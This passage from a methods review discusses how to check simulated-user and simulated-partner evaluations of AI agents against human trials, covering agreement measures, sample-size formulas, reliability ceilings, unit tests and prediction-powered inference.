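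The choice of simulated user also affects an agent's success rate. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If two developers test their agents with different simulated users, a gap of this size between the agents may be due entirely to the difference in users.

Success rates also differed between speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) and speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education and experience with AI. No one has tested whether the same agent is best for both groups.

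τ-bench's pass mark is another source of error. People in Zhou and colleagues' trial judged 71% of the failed conversations successful, and judged 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agent could therefore rank high on the benchmark and low in people's opinion even if the simulated users were perfect. *J-tau* adds that some tasks are impossible to solve and that the way the benchmark combines scores flatters some models, which could change the order of agents whoever plays the customer.

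### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users are more polite than people and give more information at once. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15% of people's. Just 1% of GPT-4o's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's. People also accused the agent more often and changed their approach less when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the agent in an "easy mode".

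The causes of failure differ too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in about half of the failures with simulated users, but in a quarter of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 40% of the failures with simulated users and 62% of those with people.

An agent that checks what the customer means might prevent many of the failures that people cause, while one that is only good at carrying out clear requests would do better in simulation. The two agents' ranking with simulated users could therefore be reversed with real ones, but testing this would require running both agents with the same simulated users and the same group of people.

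### Fitting simulated users to human conversations

Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to simulate a user, using their participants' conversations. It learned to produce a person's next message or final answer from the question and the conversation so far. Each message a participant wrote was one training example, as was each final answer. The training conversations covered 237 questions, and the test used 159 others.

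The table shows how well each method predicted people's accuracy on the test questions:

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o chatbot | Average error | Correlation, Llama chatbot | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

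Training the simulated user raised the correlations by 0.22 and 0.26. Before training, it rarely made the mistakes people make, so the chatbots answered too many questions perfectly. Its correlations were lower than those from a test with no user. After training, they were higher than that test's, though only slightly for Llama.

These correlations show which questions people find hard with a given chatbot, but not which chatbot they do better with. The simulated user was also trained on conversations with the same two chatbots used in the test. A developer would need to know whether it can predict people's results with a chatbot that wasn't in its training data.

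Training on other kinds of human data has been less successful. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to write like users or behave like people. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, these models scored between 47 and 67. The best general-purpose model scored 76, and separate groups of people compared with each other scored 93. The agent succeeded less often with the four specialised models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the models' difficulty following the task instructions.

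Changing the prompt is easier than training, but the results are mixed. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulated user to be less polite brought its results closer to those of some groups it had represented badly. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the gap between its success rates and people's, averaged across levels of difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points.

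## How should a simulated evaluation be checked against human trials?

A developer can check a simulated test by having people play with some of the same agents and comparing the two rankings. Most of the comparisons discussed above come from trials that researchers ran to show that a new training method works. A trial meant to check the simulator needs a different choice of agents, and researchers must record the simulator's predictions before anyone plays.

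### A protocol

1. Decide what the simulated test is for, such as picking one agent for release, making a shortlist, or deciding whether to keep each change to an agent. Then choose a measure of agreement to suit, and set a pass mark in advance. For a shortlist of three Overcooked agents, it might be that people score at most five points a game less with the best agent on the list than with the best agent in the trial.
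2. Choose agents from several training methods, close enough in quality that a developer would have trouble picking one. Include some that the simulator ranks low, in case it has missed a good one, and leave any hopeless agent out of the main result.
3. Freeze the simulator and register its predicted order. This means saving the exact partners, agents and scoring rule, then publishing the predictions and the rules for excluding games. Dizdarević and colleagues require registration before a team can test an agent with their Hanabi proxies. Here it also stops the developer from adjusting the simulator to fit the human results.
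4. Have people play the same tasks, with the same game length and starting positions, without telling them which agent is which. Balance the order in which they meet the agents. With four agents, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are enough if equal numbers of people get each one. Every agent then appears equally often in each position and equally often straight after each of the others.
5. Record team scores and preferences separately. Ask for ratings after each agent's games and for a direct choice at the end, before showing players how their scores compare. Of the two questionnaires from Attig and colleagues, the one on perceived cooperativity suits a single stretch of play, while the one on the feeling of being a team is most informative after repeated sessions.
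6. Report how many pairs of agents the simulator ordered correctly and its selection loss, with a margin of error for each.
7. Repeat the check with a kind of agent that nobody used to build or tune the simulator. If the original trial included only agents trained by self-play, for example, the next could add rule-based agents or language models.

### How many people to recruit

Suppose the same people play with agents A and B. Subtracting each person's score with B from their score with A gives one difference per person. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed:

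*n* ≥ *σ*² × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / Δ²

Δ is the smallest average difference worth detecting, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the individual differences. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of Δ, *z*₂ is 0.84.

If the difference is 2 points and the standard deviation is 8, *n* is 64 × 7.85/4, or about 126 people. Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many, about 503. These differences and the standard deviation are assumed, and a real trial would need a pilot to estimate the standard deviation.

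A trial needs far fewer people if each person plays with both agents. If each person played with only one, and scores with each agent also had a standard deviation of 8, the trial would need 252 people per agent, or 504 in total.

Playing more games per person can also help, up to a point. The differences vary partly because of luck and partly because agent A suits some people better than others. Suppose that, with one game per agent, luck accounts for 48 of the variance of 64. Four games with each agent would cut luck's share to 12 and the total variance to 28, so 55 people would be enough. Even with unlimited games, the trial would need 32 people, because extra games don't reduce the other 16. This calculation ignores that people improve or get tired over a long session.

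Ranking two agents correctly takes fewer people than showing that their difference is statistically significant. With the same assumed values, a trial of 20 people would put the wrong agent ahead about 13% of the time, and a trial of 126 people about 0.25% of the time.

Comparing more agents requires more people or longer sessions. Five agents make ten pairs, and dividing the 5% significance level by ten to allow for ten tests raises the required number of people from 126 to about 213. Ten agents make 45 pairs. If each person has time to play with only four agents, they can compare six of those pairs, so the trial would need 945 participants for 126 people to compare each pair, even without the stricter significance level. Each person could play with all ten agents in one-minute Overcooked games, but that would be much harder in Hanabi.

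### The ceiling set by human noise

Even a perfect simulator won't match the human ranking exactly if chance affects that ranking. The reliability of a set of average scores is the share of the variation between agents that comes from real differences, not chance. It limits the correlation that a comparison can be expected to show:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of simulated scores × reliability of human scores)

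Suppose the agents' true average scores with people have a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each measured score. The reliability of the human scores is then 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69. The simulated scores might have a reliability of 0.99, since programs can play thousands of games. The expected correlation between a perfect simulator's scores and the human scores would then be √(0.99 × 0.69), or about 0.83. A correlation of 0.80 would be almost as good as possible, although it might look mediocre compared with 1.

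Researchers can estimate the reliability of the human scores by splitting the participants:

1. Divide them at random into two equal groups.
2. Calculate each agent's average score in each group.
3. Calculate the correlation *r* between the two lists of averages.
4. Convert it to the reliability for the full group, which is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), because averages from twice as many people are more reliable.
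5. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

If *r* is 0.60, the reliability is 0.75. With almost perfectly reliable simulated scores, the ceiling is √0.75, or 0.87. An observed correlation of 0.65 would then suggest a true correlation of about 0.75 (0.65/0.87).

Wang and colleagues could do this with the records from their Overcooked trial, because each participant played with every agent. If people play with only some of the agents, each half needs a similar mix of pairings. The same method works for preference ratings. For the simulator, splitting the partners is better than splitting the games because a different set of partners could change the ranking.

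The correction is unreliable when there are few agents. With five, the correlation between the two halves of the human data is very uncertain, and dividing by a low ceiling can produce a corrected correlation above 1. A very weak agent also makes the human scores look more reliable, because both halves rank it last. The formula is exact only for Pearson's correlation and approximate for rank correlations. It is therefore safest to report both the observed and corrected correlations.

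A low ceiling can mean that the trial was too small or that people do about equally well with all the agents. More participants would help show which.

### Margins of error for agreement

Researchers can estimate a margin of error by randomly drawing a new group of the same size from their participants, allowing repeats, and recalculating every agent's average. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the resulting selection losses as the interval. The same method gives an interval for the share of agent pairs that the simulation and the human trials rank in the same order.

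It also helps to separate the pairs of agents that the human trial ordered clearly from those too close to call. Suppose a trial of five agents clearly orders six of the ten pairs and leaves four undecided. If the simulator orders five of the six clear pairs correctly, reporting "five of six, with four undecided" is more informative than a percentage of all ten, because the trial can't show whether the simulator ordered the other four correctly.

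Estimates of selection loss are biased upward, which matters when agents perform similarly. The agent with the highest average in a trial has usually had some luck, so the simulator's choice looks worse than it is. If two agents are equally good and the standard error of their difference is 0.7 points, the estimated selection loss averages about 0.3 points, though the true loss is 0. One remedy is to use half the participants to identify the best agent and the other half to measure how far it is ahead of the simulator's choice.

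The agreement between simulated and human trials may depend on which agents are tested. A simple check is to leave out the agents from one training method at a time and see how much the agreement changes. If it depends on a single method, the simulator may not be much use for comparing agents trained in other ways.

### Tuning a simulator to match reality

Robotics researchers have measured how well a simulator predicts reality and then tried to improve it. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine agents that steer a robot to a given point in a room. They scanned a real room containing cardboard obstacles to make a simulated copy, then ran the same routes in both. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

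With the settings from a 2019 competition, almost every agent reached its goal nearly every time in simulation, but their success rates in the real room varied widely. One cause was that the agents had learned to cut corners by exploiting the way a simulated robot slid along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real robot stopped when it hit something.

Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. They kept the combination with the highest correlation between simulated and real results, which had no sliding and no movement error. The table shows the effect of this choice. All rows except the success rate are based on a score from 0 to 1 that also rewards short routes, and the last two are new calculations from the published averages.

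| Agreement with the real robot | Competition settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, success rate | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Pearson correlation, route score | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Selection loss | 0 | 0 |

Tuning improved every measure except selection loss, which was already 0 because the agent with the best route score in the real room also came first in both versions of the simulator. However, its lead over the runner-up was only 0.01 with the competition settings, compared with 0.06 after tuning, so the correct choice was partly luck. A developer who compared every new version of an agent in the simulator would have gained much more from the tuning than one who only wanted the winner.

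The tuned correlations are probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues calculated them with the same nine agents they had used to choose the settings. All nine also came from the same training algorithm and differed mainly in their sensors and the simulator settings they trained with. There was a good reason to turn off sliding regardless of its effect on the correlation, but not to remove movement error, since real robots don't move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error was wrong.

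Someone tuning a simulated Overcooked partner could run into the same problem. If they try enough settings, some combination will match the human ranking of five agents by chance, so the last step of the protocol uses a new kind of agent.

Another robotics project, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), reports a correlation of −0.475 between results on an existing set of simulated tests and on real robots. With simulations that copied the real test conditions more closely, the correlation was 0.895. The two sets of simulations differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most. It suggests checking for simple mismatches, such as game length, before attributing a disagreement with human trials to the simulated partner.

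### Unit tests for rare situations

A human trial can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent gets stuck in one game out of 500, a trial of 126 games has a 78% chance of missing it, but the public would find it quickly.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a method from software engineering. A unit test puts a program in one specific situation and checks whether it does the right thing. They thought of awkward situations in Overcooked, watched and played with trained agents to find more, and kept only those in which the right response was obvious. Here are some examples:

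| What the agent must cope with | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual kitchen | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| An unusual partner | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Move out of the way |
| A partner it can identify only by watching | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's work |

Each test has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because small changes can affect what a trained agent does. The score is the share of 50 attempts that succeed.

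Knott and colleagues checked whether the tests were reasonable by giving them to a hand-designed planning program. It passed 86% of the tests with unusual kitchens, 95% of those with unusual partners and 75% of those that require watching the partner. None of the trained agents scored above 65% overall.

Knott and colleagues also measured each agent's average score with 20 simulated partners, half of them behaviour clones and half planning programs. These scores often disagreed with the unit test results. Starting practice games from situations in recorded human games improved the agents' unit test results, but their average scores stayed the same or fell. Practising with a mixture of clones and planners raised the average score without changing the unit test results much. Knott and colleagues think the score probably rose because the 20 test partners were the same kind of mixture.

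These results don't show which measure is closer to results with people. Knott and colleagues turned to unit tests because, in preliminary trials, human players varied too much to give a clear answer without a huge sample. The designer chooses how much each situation counts in these tests, but people meet some situations far more often than others, so the tests are better for finding faults than for ranking agents.

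Unit tests can also check the simulated partner. Knott and colleagues ran theirs on the clones as well as the tested agents. A clone that ignores a soup on the counter will lower the scores of agents that leave soups there for a partner to deliver, even if people would deliver them.

### Correcting a large simulation with a small trial

Researchers can use human trials to correct a simulator's results as well as to decide whether to accept or reject the simulator. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that uses a small number of real results to correct a large number of predicted ones.

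Suppose a developer wants to know how far agent A leads agent B with people. The developer runs the simulation for *N* cases, and for another *n* cases has both a person's result and a simulated result to match. The estimate is

lead with people = average simulated lead over the *N* cases + average of (human lead − simulated lead) over the *n* matched cases

For example, A might lead by 12 points on average in 5,000 simulated cases. In 50 matched cases, it leads by 11 points in simulation and by 5 with people. The correction is 5 − 11 = −6, so the estimate is 12 − 6 = 6 points. This is slightly more than the 5 points from the human trial alone because, judging by the simulation, the 50 cases were a little less favourable to A than usual.

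If the matched cases are a random sample of the same population as the rest, the estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulator is. A poor simulator can still make it less precise. According to Chen and colleagues, the variance of the estimate is

variance = *σ*ₛ²/*N* + *σ*ₑ²/*n*

where *σ*ₛ² is the variance of the simulated leads and *σ*ₑ² is the variance of the human lead minus the simulated lead. More simulation shrinks only the *σ*ₛ²/*N* part. The rest depends on how closely the simulated results follow the human ones from case to case.

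*PPI++* (2023) introduced a version of PPI that multiplies the simulated results by a weight, *λ*. Setting *λ* to 0 leaves out the simulation, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The next table compares the methods' variances (lower is better) for 50 people and 5,000 simulated cases, assuming human and simulated leads both have a standard deviation of 8 points.

| Correlation between human and simulated leads | Variance, people only | Variance, ordinary PPI | Variance, best weight |
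|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 1.80 | 1.17 |
| 0.6 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

With a correlation of 0.3, ordinary PPI is worse than ignoring the simulation. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that, with the best weight and plenty of simulated cases, the number of people needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.6 would cut the number by 36%, from 126 people in the earlier example to about 81.

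But the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same small human trial. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimating the weight can lose more precision than the simulation adds. For normally distributed results and unlimited simulation, the weighted method helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.24 for a trial of 20 people and 0.09 for a trial of 126.

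Using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also tends to make the margin of error too small. To address this, Mani and colleagues examine choosing the weight with one half of the data, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. Splitting the data this way raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 people and 0.13 for 126.

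### PPI in robotics

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used PPI to test programs that control a robot arm. They made a digital model of each real object the robot had to pick up and tested the same program on it in simulation. They used 60 matched objects or trials at a time and added hundreds of simulated ones.

For one program, the real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.72, and PPI reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When the second program started only from easier positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and PPI didn't reduce the number of real trials needed.

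The rule of thumb predicts savings of 52% and 35% for the two successful cases. Badithela and colleagues probably saved less because they used ordinary PPI with a weight of 1, and a more cautious margin of error that remains valid in small samples. A developer planning a human trial should therefore treat the rule as a best case.

They also reduced noise by running 20 simulated trials from slightly different positions for each real starting position and averaging the results. The same could work in games, where a simulated partner can play the same deck or kitchen many times. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a similar procedure for robot arms, in which researchers randomly choose which cases to run on the real robot. Choosing only the easy or interesting ones would bias the correction.

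### Why it is hard to match a person

In robotics, a matched case is an object in a particular position, which researchers can copy in simulation. In a coordination game, they can copy the kitchen or the deck, but much of the result also depends on the person. Two people playing the same deck with the same agent may give different hints on the first turn and end up playing very different games.

Matching only the deck would help if some decks favour agent A and others favour agent B, both with people and in simulation. Otherwise the correlation would be close to zero. A better match would need a simulated counterpart with similar skill and habits for each person. Knott and colleagues considered training one clone per player in Overcooked, but couldn't get enough games from each person to make the clones work.

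PPI for two agents also depends on how well the simulator predicts which people will do much better with A than with B, which is different from ranking the agents correctly. A simulator could put every pair of agents in the right order but predict the same lead for every person, and it then wouldn't reduce the number of people needed. If another simulator wrongly put B ahead of A but was off by the same 10 points for everyone, PPI would correct the error almost perfectly.

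The correction applies only to the agents that people played with. A developer with a dozen candidates would need matched human games for all of them, so PPI is better suited to comparing two or three finalists than to choosing a shortlist.

In one possible design, researchers would take a large group of regular players on a site such as hanab.live, build a simulated counterpart of each from their past games, and run all the counterparts with both agents. They would then invite a random sample of those players to play with the agents themselves. The counterparts would have to be fixed before the new games, because fitting them to the results they are meant to predict would make the match look better than it is. It is unclear whether enough players have long enough records, or whether counterparts built from games between people would react realistically to an unfamiliar agent. A pilot could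 measure the correlation, and if it fell below Mani and colleagues' threshold, the researchers would do better to analyse the human games alone.
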